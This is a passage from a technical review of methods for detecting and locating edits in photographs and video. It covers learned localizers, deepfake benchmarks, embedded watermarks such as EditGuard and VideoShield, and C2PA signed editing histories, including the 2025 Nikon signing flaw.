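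RelayFormer was tested on MOSE100, a set of 100 videos from *Video Inpainting Localization with Contrastive Learning* (2024), which introduced the localizer ViLocal. Three methods had removed objects from the videos. RelayFormer's F1 was between 0.67 and 0.70, and TruFor's was between 0.35 and 0.41. Without any exchange of information between squares, RelayFormer's average was 0.612. Exchange within each frame raised it to 0.675, and exchange between frames added only another 0.013, so most of the evidence RelayFormer uses comes from single frames.

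Even so, training on photographs alone isn't enough. A version trained only on edited photographs had an F1 of 0.08 on MOSE100, compared with 0.69 for one trained only on inpainted video. But on videos with pasted objects, the version trained on photographs did better than one trained on pasted objects in video (0.46 versus 0.26). Huang and colleagues conclude that training on photographs helps when the photographs and videos contain the same type of manipulation.

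### VICA, step by step

*VICA* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each part of a video is consistent with its surroundings. It uses V-JEPA 2.1, a Meta model trained to predict numerical descriptions of hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels.

The program takes 16 frames at 384 × 384 pixels and divides them into 4,608 blocks, each 16 × 16 pixels and two frames long. It then makes two partly hidden copies. The first hides 20% of the blocks in the first eight frames and 80% of those in the last eight, and the second hides the rest. Each block is therefore hidden in exactly one copy, where V-JEPA predicts it from its visible neighbours and the other half of the clip.

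Next, the program compares the predicted descriptions *P* with the descriptions *Y* of the complete clip. For two successive time steps, 1 and 2, it calculates

S₁ = P₁ − Y₁ and S₂ = P₂ − Y₂
F = P₂ − Y₁
B = P₁ − Y₂

*S* measures disagreement at one moment, while *F* and *B* compare neighbouring moments, so they respond to motion. A small trainable network turns these differences into each block's probability of containing an edit.

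Authentic content can also be unpredictable, such as when a bird flies into the frame, so a large difference doesn't prove an edit. The network therefore receives every number in the differences and learns which patterns accompany editing. With the differences as input, it had an IoU of 0.73 on AINPAINT, compared with 0.65 for the same network using V-JEPA's ordinary descriptions.

Lin and colleagues trained VICA and several other localizers on AINPAINT clips made with two removal methods, then tested them on clips made with eight methods, including those two. They also trained VICA on authentic and wholly generated videos. One of the other localizers is TruVIL, from *Trusted Video Inpainting Localization via Deep Attentive Noise Learning* (2024). The last column shows the share of blocks in authentic AINPAINT videos that each localizer wrongly marked.

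| Localizer | IoU on AINPAINT | IoU on MOSE100 | Authentic blocks marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLocal | 0.12 | 0.19 | 4.97% |
| TruVIL | 0.15 | 0.34 | 6.94% |
| RelayFormer | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.32% |
| AINPAINT's localizer | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.07% |
| VICA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.39% |

VICA has the best averages, but it leads AINPAINT's own localizer on the AINPAINT dataset only because of one removal method, the diffusion model CoCoCo. On CoCoCo's edits, VICA scored an IoU of 0.64, against 0.24 for AINPAINT's localizer. Across the other seven methods, AINPAINT's localizer was slightly ahead, at 0.75 to 0.74. CoCoCo may still be the most relevant of the eight, since current editors also use diffusion. The test left out AINPAINT's ninth method, DiffuEraser, which is also a diffusion model.

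The training clips and the scoring also affect the ranking. RelayFormer's IoU on MOSE100 was about 0.55 in its own study and 0.73 in this comparison, while ViLocal's fell from an average of 0.49 to 0.19. Lin and colleagues count a whole block as edited if it contains one edited pixel, which enlarges the true masks and reduces the penalty for errors along their borders.

A false positive rate of 0.39% amounts to about 18 falsely marked blocks in every 16 frames. At that rate, an hour of video at 25 frames a second would contain about 100,000. Lin and colleagues found these blocks mostly in featureless areas such as sky and water. They don't report how many authentic videos contained at least one, which an examiner would need to know.

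Compression made all three methods less accurate at locating edits. After ordinary H.264 encoding, VICA's IoU on AINPAINT fell from 0.73 to 0.61, and the newer HEVC format had almost the same effect. The IoU of AINPAINT's localizer fell to 0.57 with H.264 and 0.54 with HEVC. RelayFormer lost 28 to 34 points, although it had nearly matched VICA on MOSE100.

### Why an average can hide a short edit

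A simple way to judge a whole video is to score each frame and average the scores. Suppose a 900-frame clip contains 15 edited frames, and a detector gives each of these 0.9 and every authentic frame 0.1. The average is

(15 × 0.9 + 885 × 0.1) / 900 = 0.11

An untouched clip would average 0.10, so the clip's overall score barely changes even though the detector has detected every edited frame. The same dilution hides a small edit in a large photograph.

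Taking the highest frame score has the opposite weakness. If one authentic frame in 1,000 gets a high score by mistake, and these errors are independent, 59% of untouched 900-frame clips will contain at least one. Averaging over short windows is a compromise. A window covering exactly the 15 edited frames scores 0.9, and a single wrongly scored frame can't raise a window's average much. To classify a whole clip, VICA uses a "soft maximum", which gives the most suspicious moments more weight without relying on only one.

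In *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026) inserted a generated segment of several seconds into each of 100 authentic videos, after which the original footage continued. A classifier built on DINOv3 judged each frame separately and had an F1 of 0.26. Labeling every frame as generated would have given an F1 of about 0.45, because 29% of the frames were generated.

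Comparing neighbouring frames worked better. Umur and colleagues measured the distance between the DINOv3 descriptions of each frame and the next. They used a Z-score, as ManTra-Net does within a picture, to find distances that were unusually large for their surroundings. The program marked everything between the first and last of these as edited. Without training on edited video, this method had a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.65.

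The program also flagged 5 of the 100 authentic videos. In one of them, a sudden change of light or a jerk of the camera led it to mark 406 frames. An ordinary cut between two shots would probably cause the same error, so the method suits continuous recordings better than edited news footage. Because the program marks everything between two jumps, one stray jump can greatly lengthen the marked section. In one edited video, it marked 323 frames when only 161 were generated.

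### Replaced words

The largest benchmarks for locating edits in time show people speaking. LAV-DF, from 2022, has 136,304 videos of 153 people, according to *GEM-TFL* (2026). *AV-Deepfake1M* (2023) introduced more than a million clips with better synthetic voices and faces. *AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) expanded that set to about 2 million clips of 7,109 people.

For the newest set, a language model changed the meaning of each transcript by inserting, replacing or deleting words. Other models generated the new speech in the speaker's voice and the matching lip movement. Some clips have a new voice with the original picture, and others have the original voice with a new picture. The rest of each recording stayed authentic, apart from simulated faults such as blur, compression and background noise.

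A localizer proposes intervals and ranks them by suspicion. Average precision (AP) is high when correct intervals rank above wrong ones. An interval counts as correct only if its IoU with the true interval, measured in time, reaches a set level. A level of 0.95 is very strict for a single word. If the word lasts 0.4 seconds, an interval that contains all of it can be at most about 0.02 seconds too long, which is half a frame at 25 frames a second.

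These are some of the AP scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Method | IoU ≥ 0.5 | IoU ≥ 0.75 | IoU ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV-DF | BA-TFD+ | 96.3 | 85.0 | 4.4 |
| LAV-DF | AuViRe | 98.2 | 94.7 | 45.8 |
| LAV-DF | WAFL | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | DiMoDif | 86.9 | 76.0 | 5.4 |
| AV-Deepfake1M++ | BA-TFD+ | 14.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| AV-Deepfake1M++ | Pindrop Labs | 77.9 | 66.5 | 34.3 |

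WAFL's score is nearly perfect because it takes its intervals from word timings instead of estimating the boundaries itself. In *Word-Anchored Temporal Forgery Localization* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a speech recogniser first lists every word with its start and end times. Two pretrained models then extract features from the picture and sound of each word, and a small classifier labels the word real or fake. WAFL's AP is the same at 0.75 and 0.95, which suggests that the recogniser's timings match the edits in LAV-DF almost exactly. The method would probably do worse on edits that don't follow word boundaries, and it has nothing to classify when a word has been deleted.

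Other recent methods still locate exact boundaries poorly. *LoCC* (2026), which looks for lip movement that doesn't fit the surrounding frames, reports an AP of 91 on LAV-DF at the loosest level and 2.5 at the strictest. *MG-RWKV* (2026) attributes the difficulty on AV-Deepfake1M to smoother transitions between real and fake speech, and finds that locating edits precisely there requires both sound and picture.

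The scores for AV-Deepfake1M++ come from a 2025 competition and are a better guide to how detectors perform on unfamiliar material. The test clips used different people, source videos and generation methods from the training clips. They also had new kinds of damage, including dropped frames, shuffled frames and stuttering sound. BA-TFD+ scored 96.3 on LAV-DF but 14.0 on AV-Deepfake1M++, even though the organisers had retrained it on the new set. Many things changed at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered most.

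The best team's AUC for classifying whole clips as edited or unedited was 0.978, so recognising that a clip contained an edit was much easier than locating it. The benchmark also treats dropped and shuffled frames as ordinary damage. A high score therefore does not show whether a method can detect that someone deliberately removed half a second from a recording.

### Newer editors and gaps in the evidence

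Evidence on spatial edits is less developed for video than for photographs. AINPAINT has only a tenth as many source videos as TGIF2 has source photographs, and its edits are all removals, so tests on it can't measure how well a localizer would find a replaced face or a recoloured traffic light.

AINPAINT and MOSE100 also cover a narrower range of editing tools. Neither includes video editors that follow written instructions, such as VACE and Lucy-Edit, which *VINCIE-NExT* (2026) compares. One score in that comparison measures how well an editor preserves the parts it should leave alone, and no editor can be assumed to do this perfectly. If an editor redraws every frame, localizers could fail as they do on fully regenerated photographs. We can't use AINPAINT or MOSE100 to measure how much worse localizers would perform, because neither contains the same edit in both spliced and regenerated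 form.

The benchmarks for detecting replaced words are far larger and have a public competition with hidden test labels, but their videos show people talking to a camera. Surveillance cameras often record no sound and show faces only a few pixels wide, so methods that compare speech with lip movement have little usable signal.

### Surveillance footage

There is little research on detecting edits in surveillance video. In their review, Tayfor and colleagues counted at most three studies a year from 2013 to 2022, and none in 2015 or 2016. They list methods based on sensor noise, motion, differences between frames, and WiFi or other radio signals from the scene.

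Upscale-crop edits enlarge a frame and then crop it. This also enlarges the camera's noise pattern, so an examiner who has the camera can look for the pattern at a different scale. Researchers tested this method on 1,920 forged sequences made from 120 of their own colour and infrared recordings. When they adjusted its settings for scale and quality, it identified more than 98% of the forgeries and wrongly flagged none of the authentic videos. An examiner with unfamiliar footage wouldn't know the right settings in advance.

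The evidence on AI edits comes from still frames. Wang and colleagues tested seven published localizers, without retraining them, on the main part of SurFITR, which contains spliced edits made with FLUX.1. The highest average F1 was 0.031, from TruFor, and CAT-Net scored 0.025. Both localizers did well on this kind of edit in ordinary photographs.

Failed edits can't explain the low scores, because the results were almost the same on a smaller set that people had checked. The frames come from compressed video, often of poor quality, and many of the edits are small. Training on SurFITR improved the results substantially, but the researchers still describe them as far from optimal. Changes of scene made verdicts on whole frames unstable, and small edits remained hard to locate.

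Before training, detectors were also poor at judging whether a frame had been edited. The best of ten systems, DRCT-2M, had an average AUC of 0.66, and Google's Gemini Flash 3 had 0.50. An examiner with the full recording could check the frames before and after a suspicious one, where a removed cashier might flicker or briefly reappear. SurFITR can't measure how much this would help, because its localizers receive only one frame at a time.

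## Can marks embedded in advance show where a file was changed?

All the methods so far depend on traces that a camera, file format or editing tool happened to leave. A publisher or camera maker can instead hide a known pattern, called an invisible watermark (or mark for short), in a picture before releasing it. An examiner later recovers the mark and compares it with the original pattern. The places where the two differ have probably been edited, so they form the mask.

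The mark has to be in the picture before the edit, so this method can't help with a frame from a surveillance camera that adds no mark. If someone removes a cashier from the frame and then adds a mark, the doctored version will look intact.

### How a damaged mark becomes a mask

*EditGuard* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to hide a second picture, usually plain blue, inside the photograph. With such networks, a large change to the photograph damages the hidden picture in almost exactly the same place, so the damage shows where the photograph was changed.

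To check a photograph, the program recovers the hidden picture Ŵ, compares it with the known picture W and marks each pixel *p* where

max over the three colours of |Ŵ(p) − W(p)| ≥ 0.2

Values run from 0 to 1. If a pixel's blue value should be 1, the program marks the pixel as edited when the value comes back as 0.4, but not when it comes back as 0.9.

JPEG compression also damages the hidden picture, but it does so everywhere. If heavy compression lowered the blue value to 0.7 across the frame, the rule would mark the entire photograph. A higher cut-off would prevent this but miss edits that damage the mark only slightly. The ideal mark therefore breaks under an edit and survives ordinary compression. Zhang and colleagues compared EditGuard with two earlier networks for hiding pictures, using edits made with Stable Diffusion:

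| Network | F1, no compression | F1 after JPEG at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| HiNet | 0.952 | 0.025 |
| RIIS | 0.854 | 0.833 |
| EditGuard | 0.966 | 0.920 |

One ordinary save makes HiNet's mark useless. EditGuard does better because its training included simulated compression and noise. Its training included no edited pictures, so the method isn't tied to particular editing tools.

EditGuard also hides a 64-bit code that identifies the owner. It repeats this code across the picture so that the code survives when part of the picture changes. (Codes of this kind can also help find a lost C2PA manifest, a signed record of a file's history.) The two marks together give three results. If the code is unreadable, the picture either never had a mark or has changed severely. If the code is readable and the mask shows a damaged area, this indicates a local edit. If the code is readable and the mask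 is empty, Zhang and colleagues consider the picture untampered and trustworthy.

### OmniGuard

EditGuard's fixed cut-off works poorly when the whole picture changes. *OmniGuard* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a neural network. *OmniGuard* hides a 100-bit code in each photograph, along with a picture of a pale, cloudy sky slightly adapted to that photograph. To check a photograph later, it recovers the sky and gives the network both pictures. The network learned from 20,000 examples to distinguish damage caused by edits from damage caused by compression, noise or colour changes.

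These are the F1 scores on Stable Diffusion edits:

| Later processing | EditGuard | OmniGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.951 | 0.961 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.912 | 0.938 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 0.515 | 0.810 |
| Changed brightness | 0.536 | 0.927 |

OmniGuard's mark is also fainter, typically changing a colour value by about 2 levels out of 255, compared with more than 3 for EditGuard. Under very severe processing, the hidden sky image becomes unreadable, and Zhang and colleagues expect OmniGuard to do about as well as an ordinary localizer.

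Ordinary localizers had an F1 below 0.2 on the same unprocessed edits. The comparison favors the marking systems, though, because only they could embed marks in the photographs in advance.

### When the editor redraws the surroundings

These tests used spliced edits, in which the edited region is pasted back into the marked picture. Li, Nian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* that common benchmarks do this, which guarantees that the mark survives everywhere else. When an edit regenerates the whole picture, the mark may not survive even outside the edited region. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) tested marks that cover only part of a picture and found that generative edits could damage them even from a distance. Moving the edit further from the mark didn't help, but restoring the original pixels outside the edit did.

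In *ReliaGuard*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the difference directly. They marked 300 pictures with each system and made 900 edits with Stable Diffusion 2, saving each edit in both spliced and fully regenerated form. The last column shows how much of the area outside the edit each system wrongly flagged as edited in the regenerated version. APT* is an earlier system designed for regenerated pictures.

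| System | IoU, spliced | IoU, regenerated | Surroundings wrongly marked, regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditGuard | 0.82 | 0.16 | 100% |
| OmniGuard | 0.86 | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| APT* | 0.62 | 0.51 | 3.5% |
| ReliaGuard | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.3% |

EditGuard marks everything. Its IoU of 0.16 is simply the average share of the picture that the edits covered.

OmniGuard marks almost nothing as edited, although its developers reported that it tends to mark the entire picture after a global edit. The results may differ because the developers were describing a different editor, InstructPix2Pix. OmniGuard's network was also trained on edits that left the surroundings intact, so it may have learned to detect a contrast between edited and unedited areas that regeneration removes.

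An empty mask is the more dangerous failure because OmniGuard's identifying code survives regeneration. In its developers' own test, the program read 98.8% of the code's bits correctly after Stable Diffusion redrew the whole picture. EditGuard's rule for combining the two marks treats a picture with a readable code and an empty mask as unaltered. Someone who applied that rule to OmniGuard could wrongly conclude that a regenerated edit was untouched.

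ReliaGuard handles regenerated edits better because it adjusts each picture's hidden pattern, over 200 steps, to stay readable both in the marked picture and in a copy that has passed through Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. A trained network then compares the weakened pattern in each area with its surroundings and draws the mask.

This tolerance requires a stronger mark. ReliaGuard typically changes colour values by about 6 levels, compared with about 1 for OmniGuard in the same test. Small edits are harder to outline than large ones. On regenerated pictures, the IoU was 0.76 for edits covering 3% of the picture and 0.92 for edits covering 35%. Saving at JPEG quality 75 lowered the average IoU only to 0.84, but cropping away half the picture lowered it to 0.49.

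The editor in the main test used the same autoencoder that ReliaGuard prepares its marks for. ReliaGuard's IoU was still 0.82 on edits by the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Neither test shows how well the marks would survive edits by FLUX or a chat-based editor, whose autoencoders may damage them differently.

### Flow of Truth

*Flow of Truth* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark for photographs that someone might later turn into a video. An image-to-video model moves parts of the picture, so a program can't compare the mark with the original pattern at a fixed position. The hidden pattern is meant to move with the picture. The program recovers it from each frame, estimates how far each part has moved and shifts the pixels back to approximate the original photograph.

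The system trained mostly on simulated videos, made by passing marked pictures through an autoencoder and then moving their pixels according to known patterns of motion. In tests with four video generators, the recovered pictures were closer to the original than the generated frames were. Large movements and scenes with several interacting people remained difficult. The average error in the estimated motion was 7 pixels for CogVideoX and 31 for Dreamina S2.0.

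Chen and colleagues also tested whether the pattern could locate edits in still pictures. They added a small network and trained it to turn damage to the pattern into a mask, keeping the rest of the system fixed. The table gives the Dice (F1) scores. For the last column, each picture also went through one randomly chosen kind of processing, such as compression, blur or resizing.

| Editing model | Clean | Processed |
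|---|---|---|
| ControlNet inpainting | 0.964 | 0.922 |
| SDXL inpainting | 0.968 | 0.917 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 inpainting | 0.958 | 0.909 |

After processing, the masks still covered about 97% of the edited pixels, but 11% to 12% of the pixels they marked were authentic. The researchers applied only one kind of processing at a time, whereas a platform may crop, shrink and compress the same file. They also didn't separate their results for spliced and regenerated edits, so the scores may not hold for an editor that redraws the surroundings. The test used still pictures, so it doesn't measure how well the system would find a pedestrian removed from a video.

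### VideoShield

*VideoShield* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the mark into the random noise from which a diffusion model generates a video. About half the noise values are positive and half negative. VideoShield encrypts a 512-bit message into a long, random-looking string of bits, one for each noise value, and makes the value positive if its bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The noise still has its usual distribution, so the mark needn't reduce the video's quality.

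To check a video, the program runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, then reads the bits from the signs of the noise values. Bits from untouched areas should mostly match the original string, while bits from new content should match only about half the time.

Each position in a frame has just four bits, which is too few for a reliable judgement. By chance, one position in 16 would match completely. The program therefore also averages over larger blocks. With *n* independent random bits, the share that match has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*:

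| Block | Bits | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 position | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 × 2 positions in 2 frames | 32 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 positions in 4 frames | 256 | 0.03 |

Larger blocks give fewer false alarms but blur the edges of the mask, so VideoShield combines all three sizes.

Each frame has its own string of bits, so the program can also detect when frames have been swapped, inserted or dropped. It compares every frame with every original string to find where the frame belongs, and a frame that matches none of them was probably inserted. After these edits, it placed every frame correctly in 16-frame videos from the generator ModelScope, and about 94% of frames correctly in videos from Stable Video Diffusion.

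F1 for objects removed with ProPainter, a video inpainting method, was 0.91 on videos from ModelScope and 0.76 on videos from Stable Video Diffusion. In a test that replaced parts of ModelScope videos, the average of five localization scores fell from 0.91 to 0.84 after MPEG-4 compression and to 0.56 after added noise. Adjusting the cut-offs for such damage raised the score on noisy videos but lowered it to 0.81 on clean ones.

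VideoShield can't protect dashcam or surveillance footage because its mark has to be embedded when a model generates the video. An intact mark means that nobody has changed the video since it was generated, although everything in it is synthetic.

### Marks that AI editors add to their output

With EditGuard, damage to the mark is evidence of an edit. An AI company can also mark whatever its editor produces, so that the mark's presence is evidence of an edit. Google's SynthID is a well-known example.

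When a photograph has one small change, the meaning of a positive reading depends on which pixels carry the mark. If the editing tool marks its whole output, a real street scene with a recoloured traffic light gives the same reading as a wholly synthetic street. The reading shows that the file came from a particular company's tool, but not what the tool changed. Such a mark on the Westbrook police photograph would have shown that AI was used, but would not have located the garbled packaging.

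In a spliced edit, only the new content keeps the mark, so a detector that reads the mark separately at each pixel could outline the edit. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) describes detectors that work pixel by pixel, although they are usually meant to find where a publisher's mark is missing. But a small edit may contain too little of the mark to read. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* found that larger marked regions were associated with better recovery of the hidden message and more accurate location of the marked region.

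Finding no mark is weak evidence that a photograph is authentic, because the editing software may not add marks, or later processing may have removed the mark.

### Lost, outdated and forged marks

*RecoverMark* (2026) warns that an attacker can try to remove a mark that locates edits by breaking, either before or after making the edit. If the removal succeeds, the examiner has no pattern to compare and might not be able to tell the picture from one that never had a mark. Li and colleagues note that a later mark can also suppress an earlier one. An AI editor that adds its own mark could therefore weaken the publisher's, even in parts of the picture that look unchanged.

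Attackers can also forge a valid mark on another file, so an edited or synthetic picture may appear to come from a trusted source. *CSGuard* (2026) studies this problem for marks that, like VideoShield's, are read by running the generator backwards. Its defence ties the mark to a secret held by authorised users, which reduced the success rate of forgery attacks from 100% to 28%. It remains vulnerable to attackers who use the same model.

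A genuine mark can also mislead, because it may survive an edit that the publisher never approved. Li and colleagues address this by combining the mark with an online record of which version is current. Each time the publisher approves a revision, their program re-marks the whole picture and labels each cell of a 16 × 16 grid with the revision that last changed it.

One study followed 480 pictures through four releases, keeping the AI editor's complete output each time. The system flagged 94% of unapproved edits. After three revisions, its map of the latest approved change had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.93. The map shows what the publisher recorded as changed, to the nearest grid cell, so it can't outline unapproved edits by anyone else.

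## What can a signed editing history say about a small change?

A camera or editing program can also record what it did to a picture and attach the record to the file. Unlike a watermark, the record can describe an edit in words. The main open standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which built on earlier projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A record in this format is called a C2PA manifest, and the public knows it as Content Credentials.

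### Inside a manifest

C2PA (2026) defines the format in version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026. Version 2.4 has since followed. A manifest begins with assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model or an edit. The program that writes the manifest lists these assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature using the matching certificate, which names the signer.

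A hash is a fixed-length number that a program calculates from any amount of data. In its guidance for developers, C2PA recommends SHA-256, which always gives 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different result, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. One assertion, the hard binding, holds a hash of the picture file itself. The program that checks a manifest, called a validator, makes three comparisons:

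| Comparison | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|
| Signature with claim | The claim changed after signing |
| Each assertion with its hash in the claim | A statement changed after signing |
| Picture file with the hard binding | The file changed after signing |

The file hash has to leave out some bytes, including those of the manifest, which doesn't exist yet when the program calculates the hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, calls this "weak file integrity" because a validator can't detect changes to the excluded bytes. It argues that the protection should extend to all other metadata in the file. Removing a person changes the picture data, which the hash normally covers.

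A manifest also has to record how the file began. An earlier edition of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, lists the possible actions, including "created" for a new photograph or generated picture and "opened" for a file made by editing an existing one. The "opened" action points to the earlier file as an ingredient. An ingredient can be a "parent" (the earlier version of the file), a "component" (a pasted-in picture) or an "input" (anything given to an AI model, such as a prompt). Ingredients can have their own manifests, so the records form a chain.

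Other actions cover cropping, resizing and colour changes. For small edits, the most important distinction is between "edited", for changes that affect the content's meaning or intent, and "enhanced", for changes that don't, such as noise reduction.

An action can also have a source type. The standard software library, Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4*, takes source types from a list by IPTC, a standards body for the news media, along with a few of C2PA's own. IPTC has one term for pictures made entirely by a trained model and another for composites that combine such material with other media, which fits an inpainted photograph.

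Finally, an action can list the regions it changed, as rectangles, circles or polygons in a picture or as a time range in a video. One example in the specification records a change to a man's eyes throughout a video, with the description "made sure he looks like he was sleeping during the entire meeting". The format can therefore describe misleading edits of this kind, but the region list is optional, and few people making such an edit would want to describe it honestly.

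### Four ways to remove a person

A press photographer uses a camera that signs its files to take a picture of a street. The manifest records the capture and contains a thumbnail of the scene and a hash of the file. Someone then uses an AI tool to remove a man standing in a doorway.

If the tool supports the standard fully, it adds a new manifest with the original photograph as its parent. The tool records that it opened the file and edited it with generative AI, and it signs a hash of the new version. A verifier sees a valid signature from the tool's maker and a history that leads back to the camera. The tool may have marked the doorway as the changed region, but if it didn't, the specification treats the edit's location as undefined.

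The thumbnail may then be the best evidence, because the full-size original isn't in the file and a validator can test only the newest hash against the pixels. C2PA recommends keeping an ingredient's thumbnail, so the edited file can contain a small picture of the street with the man still in it. However, a distant figure might cover only a few pixels in a thumbnail.

If a tool strips the record, the file has no credentials, like most photographs online. A verifier might still recover the original manifest from an online repository if the photographer or publisher stored it there with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which is a short description of how the picture looks. C2PA calls these soft bindings. They are meant to survive resizing and compression, so they may also match the version without the man. The file hash in the recovered manifest will not match that version, but it would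 not match a harmless resized copy either. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any match found by fingerprint, and that person would have to notice that the doorway is empty.

An older program might change the pixels and copy the camera's manifest unchanged. The signature on the claim is still valid, because nobody has altered the claim, but the file hash no longer matches, so the validator rejects the manifest. An investigator can still open the camera's thumbnail and compare it with the picture, and the specification has a code for reporting a mismatch between the two.

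A tool can also discard the history and sign the file again. If it records that it opened a photograph without credentials, a verifier can see that the earlier history is missing. If it records the file as newly created, the manifest looks complete. The signature is valid in both cases, because it covers whatever the signer wrote. A verifier can still check the signer's name, which should belong to a software company or a person instead of a camera maker. C2PA also keeps a list of the authorities whose certificates it trusts, and a verifier can be wary of signers whose certificates come from other authorities.

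A publisher can have honest reasons to replace a manifest. C2PA advises against it, but gives the example of a publisher that wants to remove details of the capture and leave only its own name. In its example of malicious replacement, someone re-signs an old video of civil unrest to pass it off as recent. A news producer then searches a repository by soft binding and finds the original manifest, which has an earlier time-stamp. The search works only if the first publisher stored a copy of that manifest.

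A wholly synthetic street scene has a much simpler history:

| What happens to the record | Photograph with the man removed | Wholly synthetic picture |
|---|---|---|
| The tool records its work | Valid: a camera original, then an AI edit, perhaps with a region | Valid: created by an AI model |
| The record is missing | No credentials | No credentials |
| An old record remains | Hash fails, but the thumbnail may show the man | Nothing to inherit, and a record copied from another file would fail |
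| Someone signs afresh | Valid, but without the camera's history | Valid, but possibly with a false origin |

A verifier can learn from one entry in an honest editing history that a picture is synthetic, but an entry that reads "edited with AI" isn't enough to determine which part of a photograph is false or whether it matters.

### Why a failed hash is a weak clue

A hash doesn't measure the size of a change. Adding a caption to a protected part of the file, altering one pixel and removing a witness from the picture all cause the same mismatch. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that re-encoding or converting a picture also breaks the match, even when it looks the same. A platform that resized the untouched photograph while keeping the camera's manifest would produce the same failure as the edit that removed the man.

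Separate hashes for parts of a file can make an edit slightly easier to locate. The standard allows them for large video files, mainly so that playback can begin before the whole file has arrived. If someone replaced one stored section and copied the others byte for byte, only the hash for that section would fail. But editing programs usually re-encode the whole video, so every hash fails.

An intact hash shows that the protected data hasn't changed since signing, with a certainty no localizer can offer. The verifier still has to decide how much to trust the signer and the file's history before signing.

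### Dust spots and missing witnesses

Many retouching tools fill whatever area the user brushes over. They use the same operation to remove a dust spot or a witness, and they cannot reliably detect which removal changes the meaning of the picture. If the software records both as AI edits, photographers get a warning label for removing dust, but recording both as enhancements makes the removal of a witness look like routine retouching.

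Masnick (2026) makes a related objection to watermarks in AI-written text, arguing that a label showing only that someone used AI groups legitimate uses with harmful ones. On photographs, such a label can be unfair to the person who made the edit. It also gives viewers little reason to look closely at a harmful picture, because they see the same label on many harmless ones.

Recording which part of an image was edited could help considerably. A tool with a brush already has a mask, so it could record a rough outline of the filled area, showing readers whether the change was in the sky or the doorway. Tools that work from a written instruction have no such mask, and an outline of the intended change would miss side effects like the garbled packaging in the Westbrook photograph.

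An edit can also be missing from an otherwise accurate list. The specification has a field called allActionsIncluded, which a program sets to "true" if it has listed everything it did. Without that, a verifier may assume that unlisted actions took place. The specification also defines an action for recording that something happened when the program can't identify what. A history that lists only cropping is therefore weak evidence that nobody removed anything, unless the signer has also declared the list complete.

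Most viewers wouldn't see these details. C2PA describes four levels of display, from a simple sign that credentials exist to a full forensic view. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) accepts that complete details may not be practical in a social media feed and suggests letting users check a picture on a verification site. It also finds that platforms display provenance very differently. A record of the edited region helps the public only if someone opens the detailed view or a platform marks the region on the picture.

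### When the camera signs something false

C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, but the signer doesn't vouch for every statement in a manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* separates "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. An honest signer can also be wrong about the picture, as happened with a Nikon camera in 2025.

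Nikon introduced its signing service on the Z6III in August of that year, mainly for media organisations. In early September, a user named Adam Horshack showed that the multiple-exposure function could bypass the authenticity check, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. He first demonstrated this with a photograph of a screenshot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

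A camera that can sign a wholly synthetic picture of a pug could presumably also sign a real street scene with one person removed. A verifier would then see a valid camera signature and no edit in the history, and the rest of the scene would match other photographs of the same place.

Nikon suspended its Authenticity Service, citing only "an issue" in a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*. PetaPixel pointed out that the suspension alone only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate issued so far. Revocation has to reach everyone who checks pictures, and heise's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the falsified pictures.

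Revoking a certificate also can't separate honest pictures from forged ones signed in the same few weeks. The specification lets a validator use a trusted time-stamp to establish that someone signed a picture before the certificate lost its validity, but honest and forged pictures from that period would have similar time-stamps. Rejecting them all would protect verifiers but penalize photographers who had done nothing wrong.

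*Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends that certificates reflect how secure a device or program is. A verifier could then give more weight to a signature from protected hardware than to one from an ordinary app. C2PA started a conformance programme in 2025 that certifies the products that write and check manifests, along with the authorities that issue certificates.

### Apple's signed original

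Apple takes a different approach that suits partial edits unusually well. Its iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, can keep a signed version of what the sensor recorded alongside the ordinary photograph. Apple (2026) describes this Reference Image as a digital negative that users can compare with the main picture to see whether anyone has edited it.

Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the phone's sensor has its own secret key and signs the raw data before any processing. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and time-stamps limit when the picture could have been taken. If the user later asks for a reference image, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the data viewable, and sign the result.

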